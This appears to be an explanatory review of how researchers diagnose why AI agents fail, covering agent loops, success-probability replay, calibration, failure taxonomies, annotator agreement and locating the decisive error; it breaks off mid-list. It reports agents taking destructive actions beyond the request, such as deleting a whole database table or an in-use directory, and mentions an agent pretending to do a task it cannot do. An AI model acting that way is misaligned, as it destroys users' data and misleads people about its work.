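# Attributing the failures of AI agents to their causes

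## What it means to attribute an agent's failure to a cause

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web search, and reading the results. When an agent fails, the people who run it have to work out why before they can decide what to fix. Attributing the failure means judging what caused it. The cause may be a fact the agent lacked, a risk it underestimated, a plan that could not work, or something outside the agent.

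When an agent fails, the cause is often something other than the model, though it is natural to blame the model first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records on agents that write software, and found that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. If a company retrains its model when the cause is a broken tool, it pays for the training without fixing the tool.

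### The agent loop

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and limits. The agent's environment is everything it acts on but does not control, such as servers, files, websites and people. Distinguishing the model from the harness matters when assigning blame, because the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. The paper cites SWE-agent, an early coding agent whose designers raised its test scores substantially by redesigning the interface between model and computer without changing the model.

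*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the working cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model then returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a message without a tool call.

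A run is one attempt at a task, and it leaves a record that most papers call a trajectory. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes each step of the record as containing the model's reasoning, its proposed action, the action actually taken and the observation that came back. The record is most of the evidence an investigator has, but it is distinct from the result. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing that a flight is booked, but the run succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

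### Why a failed action differs from a wrong answer

A chatbot's wrong answer is usually recoverable, because the user notices the mistake and discards the reply, and nothing else has changed. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) contrasts this with the failures of agents, whose effects outlast the conversation. One of its examples comes from a catalogue of failures compiled by Microsoft's AI Red Team. A user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record, and the agent deletes the entire database table, which a follow-up message can't restore.

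An agent's actions also build on one another, so an unchecked assumption at step two carries into every later step. Huo and colleagues describe an agent that misreads the user's instruction at the start and implements the wrong thing, with no sign of trouble until it falls into an infinite loop. Runs that resolve software issues often exceed 40 steps, so a failure can become visible long after the mistake that started it.

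Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian observe that when an agent guesses to fill a gap in its knowledge, it typically doesn't log the guess. In that case, someone searching the record for the bad step won't find the guess there.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

"What went wrong?" can mean at least three things: whether the run failed, whether a decision was poor given what the agent could see at the time, or what should change.

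Deciding whether a run failed means comparing its result with the success criterion, but the criterion can be at fault. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found that an agent can fail "through no fault of its own" if a task asks for a script without saying where to save it and the tests look in one particular place. In another test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline policy that gave the user a better solution than the intended one, but the test marked the run as a failure.

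Whether the decision was poor depends on decision-time information, which is what the agent could see when it chose the action, not what became known later. What should change is a separate question. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a customer-service agent for a food-delivery company, stresses that a confirmed failure does not establish that the model should change. The fault may lie in an ambiguous policy document, in which case the document should be fixed.

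A single result can be a poor guide to whether the decision behind it was good. Suppose a bag holds 90 red balls and 10 black ones, and a bookmaker offers even odds on a $10 bet on either color. A gambler who bets on red can expect to gain 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8 per draw, but will lose one draw in ten on average. A gambler who bets on black can expect to lose $8 per draw, so betting on black is a bad decision even when a black ball comes out and the bet wins.

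Agents can also get full marks for a bad decision that turns out well by luck. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point to AgentBench, a suite of agent tests that scores database tasks by comparing the final table with a reference copy. So an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that looked it up.

Most people accept the distinction between the quality of a decision and its outcome when it is explained to them, but then fail to apply it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions with the odds stated. In one case, a physician chooses a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died,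 although the operation and its risk were the same.

Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a larger effect of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who had said that outcomes should not count.

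Outcomes still have some value as evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is a fair reason for suspicion when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. They also accept that results over a series of similar decisions show how likely each outcome was.

With agents, a judge has less need to infer what the agent knew from the results, because the record preserves what the model read. But the judge can still know more than the agent did. Bolin describes how Codex replaces a long history with a shorter substitute once the prompt passes a size limit. At step 80, the agent may therefore no longer see a file it read at step 5. A judge with the full record sees both steps and may fault the agent for ignoring the file.

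Sometimes the agent lacked a fact that one command would have revealed. Its ignorance then resulted from its earlier choice not to run that command. A fair judge assesses that choice by the same standard, asking whether anything at the time suggested that checking was worth the trouble.

### Success probability

Huo and colleagues ask one more thing of a failed run, namely when the failure became inevitable. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, turn that into something an experimenter can measure. Write h_t for the history of a run after t steps, that is, the task plus every action and observation so far. The success probability is

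V(h_t) = Pr(Y = 1 | h_t, π, B − t)

where Y is 1 if the run ends in success and 0 if it does not, π is the agent (model and harness together), and B − t is the number of steps left from a budget of B. In words, V(h) is the chance that this agent completes the task if it continues from history h.

To estimate V(h_t) by replay, the experimenter rebuilds the environment as it stood after step t of a recorded run, restarts the agent from there several times, and counts the successes. If six of eight restarts succeed, the estimate is 0.75. The method requires rebuilding the environment exactly, which is feasible for a folder of code but much less so once the agent has sent an email.

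V starts at the agent's ordinary pass rate on the task and ends at 0 in a failed run. The drop at step t is V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t), and the drops over a failed run add up to the starting pass rate. For example, if V starts at 0.8 and is 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 after the next four steps, three quarters of the loss happened at step two, though the error message may appear only at step four. Shen and colleagues call the late, visible sign the symptom and the earlier loss the cause.

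V can drop even when the agent has made no mistake. The history contains the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions, so V can fall as sharply when a server goes down at step two as when the agent deletes the wrong file. Shen and colleagues equate the drop with how much worse the agent's action is than its own average behaviour, but only for a deterministic environment, one that always responds to the same action in the same way. V also depends on the actual state of the environment, including facts hidden from the agent, so a decision that was sensible given the available information can still send V to zero.

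### Calibration

Stated confidence is the agent's own estimate of its chances. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. If C is the confidence that an agent states, the agent is calibrated when

Pr(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

for every value c that it states. Over all the occasions on which a calibrated agent states 95%, it succeeds on 95% of them and fails on 5%.

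The definition of calibration applies to many statements taken together, so it is a weaker requirement than it sounds. The coding agent that Shen and colleagues studied succeeded in 68% of its runs on 150 tasks, with eight runs per task. It solved 77 of the tasks every time and 28 of them never. If it had predicted a 68% chance of success before each run, it would have been perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but its estimate would have been far off for most individual tasks.

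### Cause as a counterfactual

Calling something a cause of a failure means claiming that the outcome could have been different if that one thing had been different. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding the critical step in a failed run, instructs its judge, the model that reads the record and decides what went wrong, to count an error as critical if the run could have succeeded without it. Because agents act partly at random, the claim compares two probabilities of success from the same point in the run, one with everything as it was and one with a single thing changed. If the change raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.7, the thing changed mattered a good deal, even though some of the altered runs would still fail.

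Too many things pass the test. The deleted database table, for example, would probably have survived if the user had named the exact row to delete. It would also have survived if the harness had refused to delete whole tables, or if the agent had asked before acting. All of these counterfactuals can be true at once, so the user, the harness and the agent can each count as a cause of the same failure.

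Choosing among several possible causes requires a further rule. *TRAJDEBUG* instructs its judge to prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but still introduced the error. This adds a standard of decision quality to the causal one. It also assumes that one of the agent's steps is to blame, which is uncertain when a tool or server may have failed. A maintenance team might reasonably use a different rule, such as choosing the change that would prevent the most failures for the least work.

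### A running example

In an invented example, an operator asks an agent to free disk space on a company server whose disk is 96% full. The agent lists the directories by size and finds a large one named "export_cache", in which no file has changed for 30 days. It states that it is 95% confident it can delete the directory without breaking anything. It deletes the directory, checks that the disk is now 71% full, and tells the operator that the task is complete. At 2 a.m. that night, the program that produces a nightly report stops with an error, and no report appears.

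The record does not show whether the report program used files from the directory, whether the agent could have opened any document describing such use, or whether anything else on the server changed that evening.

### Four approaches and three disputes

Researchers and engineers take four approaches to a failure like this one.

- Classifying the cause means placing the failure in a category, as *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) does with a scheme that separates a poor choice by the agent from a fault in the environment or in the evaluation.
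- Naming the responsible step means searching the record for the action that turned the run into a failure and, where several agents work together, for the agent that took it.
- Assigning responsibility before learning, as Jiang and colleagues do, means training the model only on failures that trace back to the model and sending the rest to whoever can repair the faulty part.
- Learning from outcomes alone means rewarding runs that succeed and penalising runs that fail, with no label for the cause, in the hope that good and bad luck even out over many runs.

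One dispute is whether diagnoses find causes or whether a judge who reads the record just picks out the most conspicuous mistake. Another concerns faults in the environment. If the report program stopped because of an unrelated outage, a training method that uses only the failure may penalise the agent for a deletion that did no harm. The last dispute is about what can be inferred from a failure about the agent's confidence. A calibrated agent that states 95% confidence will be wrong one time in twenty, so a single missing report is not enough to tell whether the agent was calibrated or far too confident.

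## Sorting failures into missing context, underestimated risk, flawed plans and external factors

Sorting failures by cause is useful because different causes need different fixes. If an agent lacked a fact, it needs access to that fact. If it had the facts but underestimated the danger, it needs better risk estimates or a stricter rule for when to act. If its plan could never have worked, it needs to plan better, and if an outage caused the failure, an engineer needs to restore the service.

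*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) shows on a small scale that fixing the wrong cause of a failure doesn't help. The researchers built a controller, a program that approves or blocks an agent's risky actions before they reach its tools. The controller lists the situations the agent might be in, discards the implausible ones, and approves an action only if it would be safe in all the rest. In a simulator, the controller approved an unsafe action in 2.6% of episodes when the true situation was always on the list. When the researchers left the true situation off about 10% of the time, the rate rose to 10.1%. The rule for discarding implausible situations was as accurate as before, so tuning it further could not have brought the rate back down. The same reasoning applies to real agents, but the percentages don't, because each simulated episode had only three to six possible situations.

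The idea that a program should explain a failure before learning from it is older than language models. In *Explanation Patterns* (1986), the AI researcher Roger Schank argued that people look for explanations when their expectations fail, and adapt old explanations to new failures. Christopher Owens worked on filing failed plans under general descriptions, such as the proverb "too many cooks spoil the broth", so that a program could recognise the same failure in a different field. In the 1990s, Ashwin Ram and Michael Cox built Meta-AQUA, a program that read stories and diagnosed its own misunderstandings. They distinguished cases where the program lacked the relevant knowledge, had wrong knowledge, or had the right knowledge but failed to retrieve it, and each diagnosis led to a different way of learning.

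Missing context, underestimated risk, flawed plans and external factors are working categories rather than an established taxonomy. The test for each is whether changing one thing about the run, actually or hypothetically, would change the result. Each category also has near misses, which are failures that seem to fit it but need a different label.

### Missing context

Context is missing when the agent lacked a fact that would have led it to act differently and succeed. Investigators can test this by giving the agent that fact just before the decision, changing nothing else, and seeing whether it succeeds more often. The agent that deleted "export_cache" may not have known who created the directory, but that fact doesn't count as missing context if the agent would have deleted the directory anyway.

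The way the investigator supplies the fact can affect the result. Telling an agent that a directory is in use also hints that the agent shouldn't delete it. The same agent might have overlooked the same information in a configuration file. A fairer test puts the fact where the agent would normally have come across it.

Sometimes the agent couldn't have obtained the fact it needed, because no file it could open or person it could ask would have revealed it. Whoever controls the agent's access then has to fix the problem. In other cases the agent could have looked the fact up but didn't, and the fix is to make it search more or ask more questions. The agent may also have ignored or misread the fact in its prompt, in which case more access and searching won't help.

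To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the exact prompt the model received when it made the decision, because the harness may already have removed a file the agent read earlier from the context.

Some published schemes make similar distinctions. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) has separate labels for runs in which the agent never retrieved the source it needed, runs in which it retrieved the right evidence but based its answer on the wrong part, and runs in which it had all the evidence but combined it wrongly.

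Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define three context failures precisely enough for a language model to check them against the record:

- Insufficient context means that the agent claims to lack some information and the information is indeed absent.
- Context miss means that the agent claims to lack information that it has, or reaches a definite conclusion without citing any evidence for it.
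- Wrong context means that the agent relies on facts that appear nowhere in the record, or acts on an ambiguous request without asking what the user meant.

These definitions work poorly when an agent is confident but wrong. An agent that wrongly thinks it knows enough never claims to lack anything, so the label "insufficient context" can't apply, even if the fact it needed was unobtainable. Its failure will probably be labeled "context miss" or "wrong context", which both imply that the agent mishandled the context it had.

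### Underestimated risk

An agent can have all the available facts and still act when the odds don't justify it. Suppose an action gains G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of acting is

pG − (1 − p)L

Acting is better than doing nothing when this is greater than zero, which means pG + pL > L. So the agent should act only if

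p > L / (G + L)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, an agent should act only if its chance of success is above 9/10 = 0.9. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 0.95 expects to gain 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it acts. If the true chance is 0.8, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0, and the agent should have done nothing.

The "true chance" here is the success rate across all situations that look the same to the agent. A hidden fact may decide the outcome in any one of them, which is why underestimated risk differs from missing context. Suppose an agent said there was a 95% chance that "export_cache" was safe to delete, and it wasn't safe. If 95% of directories that look like it are safe to delete, the agent judged the risk correctly but lacked a fact. If only 80% are safe, it underestimated the risk.

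An agent can also underestimate the loss. Suppose it correctly estimates its chance of success at 0.85 but puts the loss from failure at 4, when the true loss is 9. By its figures, the threshold is 0.8 and the expected value is 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25, but the true expected value is 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5. This mistake is easy to make with deletions, where the loss depends on whether a backup exists.

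A failure counts as underestimated risk if putting the correct chance and the correct loss into the decision rule would have changed the decision. An agent that states 0.97 when the true chance is 0.92 is overconfident, but both numbers are above the rule's threshold of 0.9, so its overconfidence didn't cause the failure. A good bet that happened to lose doesn't count as underestimated risk either.

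Agents can usually check before deciding whether to act. Suppose a check reliably reveals whether the action is safe but reduces the agent's return by c. An agent that checks, and acts only if the action is safe, has an expected return of pG − c. This is better than acting without a check if c < (1 − p)L. With a 0.95 chance that the action is safe and a loss of 9 if it isn't, the check is worth up to 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, nearly half of what the agent stands to gain. So an agent can estimate the risk correctly, clear the threshold for acting, and still make a mistake by skipping a check worth making.

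In a simulation by Akewar and Ranjan, a controller without any checks approved unsafe actions in 2.5% of episodes and refused to act in more than half, so the agent completed only 44.7% of its tasks. Allowing up to two checks per episode raised completion to 97.4% and barely changed the rate of unsafe actions. The simulated checks were always correct, but real checks sometimes give wrong results.

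### Flawed plans

A plan is flawed if it would fail even when the agent has the right facts and an accurate view of the risks. An investigator can test for this by giving the agent both and letting it plan again. Suppose the investigator tells the disk-cleaning agent that the report program reads its files from "export_cache" and that a missing report would be a serious problem. The agent might then move the directory to another disk without updating the path in the report program. The report would still fail, even though the agent knew where the program read its files and how much the report mattered.

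An investigator can describe almost any flawed plan as missing context, because the agent didn't know the plan would fail. For the test to be informative, the investigator should supply only facts about the situation, such as which program reads which directory, and let the agent work out what follows from them.

Carrying out a sound plan badly is a different failure from making a flawed plan. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) sorts failed runs into nine categories and separates these two failures by whether the plan itself was correct. It calls a failure intent–plan misalignment if the agent misunderstood the user's goal and planned for the wrong one, and an adherence failure if the plan was right but the agent skipped a step or added an unnecessary one.

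Failures on tasks that no plan could complete can also be mistaken for flawed plans. If a user asks an agent to transcribe a recording and the agent has no tool that handles audio, a better plan won't produce a transcript. The plan is at fault only if the agent pretended to do the task instead of reporting that it couldn't.

### External factors

An external factor is a cause outside the agent's decisions, such as an outage, a broken tool or a faulty test. To check for one, investigators can rerun the same plan under normal conditions and see whether it succeeds at its usual rate. The rate matters because agents sometimes fail under normal conditions too. If a plan normally works 80% of the time, and eight of ten reruns succeed once a server outage ends, the outage explains the failure. If only two succeed, something else was wrong as well.

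Barke and colleagues include a similar question in their judge's checklist. When a safety filter or a login page has blocked the agent, the judge must decide whether the plan would have been feasible and correct without the block. To classify a failure as a system failure, the judge must find an explicit sign of connection trouble, such as a timeout, and rule out a malformed request by the agent. The second condition excludes a common case in which a tool returns an error because the agent's command was wrong.

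A judge who requires an explicit sign, such as an error message, will tend to undercount external factors, because some external faults leave no such sign. If a tool returns last month's data without any warning, the only visible mistake in the record is the agent's decision. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal.

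The opposite mistake is to attribute every error message to external factors. Bi and colleagues use the category "execution failure" for any tool response indicating that the operation didn't succeed. This includes timeouts and network trouble but also invalid input from the agent, so the label alone doesn't establish whether the agent was at fault.

Outages can also expose a weakness in the agent. If a service is down for one minute and the agent gives up instead of retrying, the outage and the lack of a retry both contributed to the failure. If maintenance is listed in the documentation for 2 a.m. every night and the agent schedules its work for that time, it failed to check the documentation.

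### Diagnosing the disk-space failure

In the disk-space run, the agent deleted "export_cache" and the nightly report failed. The record of the run is consistent with all four causes, and establishing each one would require different further evidence.

The case for missing context would be strong if the report program's settings listed "export_cache" as the directory it reads from, and if the agent left the directory alone in replays where it had seen those settings. The next question is whether the agent could have opened the settings file. If it had permission and never looked, it failed to look up an available fact. If the file was on another machine, the fact may have been unobtainable. If the agent had opened the file ten minutes earlier and the text was still in its prompt, it ignored what it knew. Akewar and Ranjan work through a very similar example, in which an agent remembers a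 directory as disposable but someone has since started using it for shared results. Checking who owns the directory and whether its path is a link to somewhere else would reveal the change.

Evidence that the agent underestimated the risk would come from other deletions. Suppose that, in the company's logs, deleting a directory untouched for 30 days broke something one time in five. The agent's chance of success was then about 0.8. With a gain of 1 for success and a loss of 9 for failure, it should have left the directory alone or checked first. If such deletions broke something only one time in fifty, the agent, if anything, overestimated the risk, and this label doesn't fit.

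If the agent knows about the report program in a replay and still breaks it, for instance by moving the files, then its planning is at fault. Its method of choosing the directory is also questionable. It relied on no file having changed for 30 days, but a program can read a file every night without changing it. If the agent uses this method on other servers, it will also delete files that are in use there.

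To check for an external factor, the investigator would look for something else that changed that evening, such as a database that went offline at 1:50 a.m. Even if there was an outage, the deletion might have stopped the report on its own. To find out, the investigator can run the report program on a copy of the server with and without the directory, each with the database on and off.

| Directory | Database | Report if only the deletion matters | Report if only the outage matters | Report if either is enough |
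|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | On | Appears | Appears | Appears |
| Deleted | On | Fails | Appears | Fails |
| Present | Off | Appears | Fails | Fails |
| Deleted | Off | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last column is a problem for anyone who defines a cause as something without which the failure wouldn't have happened. If either event was enough to break the report, then restoring only the directory or only the database wouldn't have saved it. By that definition, neither event counts as a cause, even though the agent's action would have broken the report on any normal night.

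### Published schemes

Researchers have proposed many sets of categories, few of which match these four. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a widely used taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. MAST divides 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) sorts failures into three categories: mistakes in planning and acting, in monitoring progress, and in judging the outcome. It links each type of failure to a skill the agent lacked, such as keeping track of the current state or correcting itself.

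Akewar and Ranjan list four sources of failure in their controller, not in agents in general. The controller can omit an important possibility, discard the true one as implausible, treat an unsafe action as safe, or use its checks on questions that don't settle the matter. Omitting a possibility and checking the wrong questions resemble missing context, and discarding the true possibility resembles underestimated risk. None of the four is an external factor.

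Most studies measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, or κ, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 90% of runs and would have agreed on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Scheme | Categories | How the researchers built it | How often the categories occurred | Agreement between annotators |
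|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akewar and Ranjan | 4 faults of a controller | From the parts of their own design, tested in a simulator | No counts | No annotators |
| Bi and colleagues | 10, grouped into reasoning, control flow and action | From failed runs and earlier taxonomies, tested on 303 runs with planted faults | Roughly equal, by design | Not reported |
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | 14, in 3 groups | From 150 runs of multi-agent systems | Mix varies with the task and the set-up | κ = 0.88 on 15 runs, 0.79 on new systems |
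| Barke and colleagues (AgentRx) | 9 | From runs in three settings, then applied to others, 170 in all | Misread tool output 31%, adherence failure 24%, under-specified request 12%, invented information 10%, others below 8% each | κ = 0.89 on 30 runs |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (TRACE) | 3, linked to skills | From about 10,000 runs of seven models on four benchmarks | Some patterns recur across benchmarks and models | – |

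The AgentRx percentages combine four very different groups of runs. In 39 failed runs of a retail customer-service test, the most common cause was an under-specified request (33%). In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system of several agents that browses the web and handles files, none of the failures had that cause. System failures and blocks by safety filters or websites, the two categories closest to external factors, made up 23% of failures in Magentic-One and 3% in the retail test. A figure for how often agents fail for external reasons therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the agents and their tasks.

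None of these studies can show how common each cause is in everyday use. Bi and colleagues planted faults in successful runs and spread the faults about evenly over their ten categories, so the resulting frequencies reflect the researchers' choices. Planting faults does let the researchers know what went wrong in each run, which nobody knows for certain about a natural failure.

In more than half of the AgentRx failures, the agent either misread tool output or departed from a correct plan. Misread output can count as missing context, even though the agent had the information, but departures from a correct plan don't fit any of the four causes. *BenchTrace* (2026) avoids this problem by separating system, strategy and operation failures, with the last covering incorrect low-level actions. Without an extra label for execution errors, the four-way scheme leaves about a quarter of failures like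 these unsorted.

Underestimated risk plausibly causes many failures, but no category in MAST, AgentRx or *Diagnosing with Insights* corresponds to it. One likely reason is that a judge would need to know the agent's estimate of its chances, the true chances, and how bad failure would be, and the record of a run seldom contains all of these. An agent that took a bad gamble will get some other label, perhaps for inventing information or failing to ask for clarification.

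Labels from one scheme don't correspond exactly to those in another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) maps its categories onto MAST but describes the match as many-to-one and approximate, and several of its categories have no MAST counterpart. When Barke and colleagues applied their labels to 1,022 runs from the MAST collection, 7.6% of the runs received a label that MAST lacks.

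### Overlapping causes

The obvious objection to all such schemes is that causes overlap and form chains. An agent that lacks a fact may therefore make a bad plan, which may then run into a website's access restrictions. Labeling this failure "missing context", "flawed plan" or "external factor" identifies one cause and ignores the others.

Real runs support the objection. *TRAIL* (2025) counted 841 errors in 148 runs, or between five and six per run on average. Of the Magentic-One runs in the AgentRx collection, 68% contained at least two failures, and the annotators marked 22 in one run. For the first 60 steps of that run, the agent that browsed the web repeatedly failed to find arrival times for a particular date. Because the information was still missing, the agent in charge switched to a plan to get it by email. The annotators judged this a poor strategy, but the agent kept returning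 to it until at least step 120.

One approach is to label the earliest sufficient cause, the first thing in the chain that was enough to make the run fail. Versions of this rule are common. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs, treats the first unsuccessful subtask as the root cause and ignores errors the agent corrected itself. Barke and colleagues label the earliest failure from which the agent didn't recover. This definition matters more when the aim is to name the responsible step.

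The rule is clear, but it favours early causes. Missing context usually comes before the plan based on it, so the rule will produce many "missing context" labels and few "flawed plan" labels. A judge who looks at the end of the run will make the opposite mistake and blame blocks or error messages, which tend to come last. In one AgentRx run, the agent in charge wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned accordingly, so the human annotators chose "invention of new information". The automated judge chose "guardrails triggered" because a safety filter had blocked the agent at step 51.

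The earliest cause also depends on where the record starts. An agent might lack a fact because its harness deleted a file from the prompt, and the harness might have done so because a developer set the limit too low. In that case the developer's decision came first, but it isn't in any step of the run.

Another reply is to give each failure one primary cause and any number of contributing causes. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, uses MAST this way and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the primary label. This is more useful for repairs than a single label, because removing any necessary cause prevents the failure, and the easiest cause to remove may not be the one that came first. If the arrival times were behind a paywall, for example, a subscription might fix more runs than a better planner.

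This approach can fill the list of contributing causes with harmless mistakes, because most long runs contain errors and the agent recovers from many of them. An error should count as contributing only if the run would have been more likely to succeed without it. Choosing the primary label also still requires a rule, and whichever rule is chosen will again favour early or late causes.

Judges can also abstain. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs* has a label for failures whose causes can't be reliably separated with the available evidence. The AgentRx checklist has a tenth option, "inconclusive", which judges are instructed to use sparingly. A judge should abstain on the disk-space failure until someone finds out whether the report program used the directory.

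Abstention keeps bad labels out of the data but can distort the totals. Suppose outages cause 20 of 100 failures, and 15 of those 20 outages leave no trace. If a judge abstains on those 15 failures and labels the rest correctly, outages make up 5 of the 85 labelled failures, or 6%, when the true share is 20%. Reporting the number of abstentions next to the totals at least lets readers know the shares may be off.

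Naming a primary cause and a short list of contributing causes seems the best of the three options for deciding what to repair, as long as the judge may also abstain. Most schemes use a single label, probably because it is easier to count.

### Agreement between annotators

The high κ values in the table show that trained people can apply the labels consistently, but the values slightly overstate the schemes' reliability. Cemri and colleagues measured 0.88 on 15 runs, after their annotators had discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their lower figure of 0.79, on unfamiliar systems, is a better guide to what a new user could expect. Barke and colleagues measured agreement only on the three settings from which they had derived their categories.

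Raw percentages overstate reliability because they include agreement that would occur by chance. *Ask Your Advisor* cites MAST's own validation, in which a language model matched the experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a κ of 0.77. Together, those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement.

Automated judges do worse on some of the categories that matter most here. In the retail test, under-specified requests caused 13 of the 39 failures, more than any other category. When Barke and colleagues gave GPT-5 their checklist and a log of the rules the agent had broken, it labelled none of the 13 correctly in three attempts. Such a log helps with mistakes that leave a visible trace, but an agent that fails to ask a question leaves very little. Judges can also disagree. In *MAESTRO*, several models judged the same outputs using the same definitions and still differed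 on the detailed causes.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the label is reproducible, because annotators who follow the same rule will agree whether or not the rule identifies the cause. Bi and colleagues discuss a run from Who&When, a public collection of failed runs in which people marked the step at fault. The step marked in this run is step 4, where an agent opened a page of search results without extracting anything from it. Bi and colleagues consider that a reasonable step in a search and give more weight to steps 11 and 15, where the agent kept clicking on the same page and made no progress. The run ended when a content filter stopped it. On runs like this one, three teams using different rules could each reach a κ of 0.9 among their own annotators and still disagree completely with the other teams.

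*V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had people label failures in video games without seeing the labels from its automated procedure, and the two sets of labels matched in 95% of cases. This rules out copying, but both sets could still be wrong in the same way if the people shared the procedure's assumptions about what counts as a cause.

A supposed cause doesn't explain failures if it appears just as often when agents succeed, but most studies don't check successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to both kinds of run and found incorrect verification, where the agent approves a wrong result, in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, the figures were 94% and 50%. The gap suggests that incorrect verification contributes to failure, but half of GPT-OSS-120B's successes contained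 it too, and difficult tasks may produce both more verification errors and more failures. To test whether it causes failures, researchers would have to correct the faulty verification in a set of failed runs and count how many then succeed.

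## Naming the step and the agent responsible

An engineer can learn from a cause label such as "missing context" what kind of repair a failed run needs, but not where to make it. A long run can have hundreds of steps and several agents, each with its own prompt and tools. Many researchers therefore want a diagnosis to include the step where the run went wrong and the agent that took it, so that engineers know where to change a prompt, a tool or an instruction.

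The mistakes that stand out are often the wrong ones to fix, because they may result from earlier mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which people had marked the agents' mistakes. In the software-engineering runs, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Part of that gap may arise because any step is more likely to be wrong on a hard task. But bad actions such as invalid commands made up 45% of all mistakes, and a language model used to separate new mistakes from the consequences of earlier ones classified only about a third of those bad actions as new.

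### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the step to look for. Let τ be the record of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t and replace it with a correct action. Leave everything before step t as it was, and let the later steps follow correctly from the change. Call the new run τ^(i,t). The mistake is a decisive error if

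Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

An error is decisive if correcting it alone would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the researchers blame the earliest.

Suppose two agents share the job of freeing disk space on a server. A survey agent finds directories that nobody needs, and a cleaning agent deletes them.

1. The survey agent lists the directories by size.
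2. It opens the settings of the nightly report program, which name "export_cache" as the directory the program reads, and misreads the name as "export_data".
3. It tells the cleaning agent that nothing uses "export_cache".
4. The cleaning agent confirms that no file there has changed for 30 days.
5. It deletes the directory, which has no backup.
6. It confirms that the disk is now 71% full.
7. It runs the report program as a last test, and the program stops because its files are missing.

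The error message appears at step 7, when correcting the agent's behaviour can no longer help because the files are gone. Correcting step 5 would have helped, because the cleaning agent would have left the directory alone if it had read the settings itself before deleting anything. Correcting step 2 would also have helped, and step 2 came first, so the decisive error is the survey agent's misreading. Someone who started from the error message would probably give the cleaning agent stricter rules. Tracing the failure back to the misreading might lead them instead to require the survey agent to quote the line of the settings file it relies on.

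The definition assumes that everything after the correction goes well, although the real cleaning agent might then have deleted another directory that was in use. So the definition covers whether the run could still have succeeded from that point, while the success probability V(h) measures how often this particular agent would have succeeded.

### Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When to test whether language models can find decisive errors. It contains 184 failed runs on questions that require browsing the web and handling files. Of these, 126 come from a program that assembles a new team of agents for each question, and none is longer than 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system with hand-designed agents and roles, and are 5 to 130 steps long.

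Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs. Each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels, so they discussed those cases until they agreed. Labelling was hard partly because several agents often made mistakes in the same run, and the experts had to decide which mistakes were serious enough to count.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the same job under three procedures:

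- All at once: the model reads the whole record and names an agent and a step.
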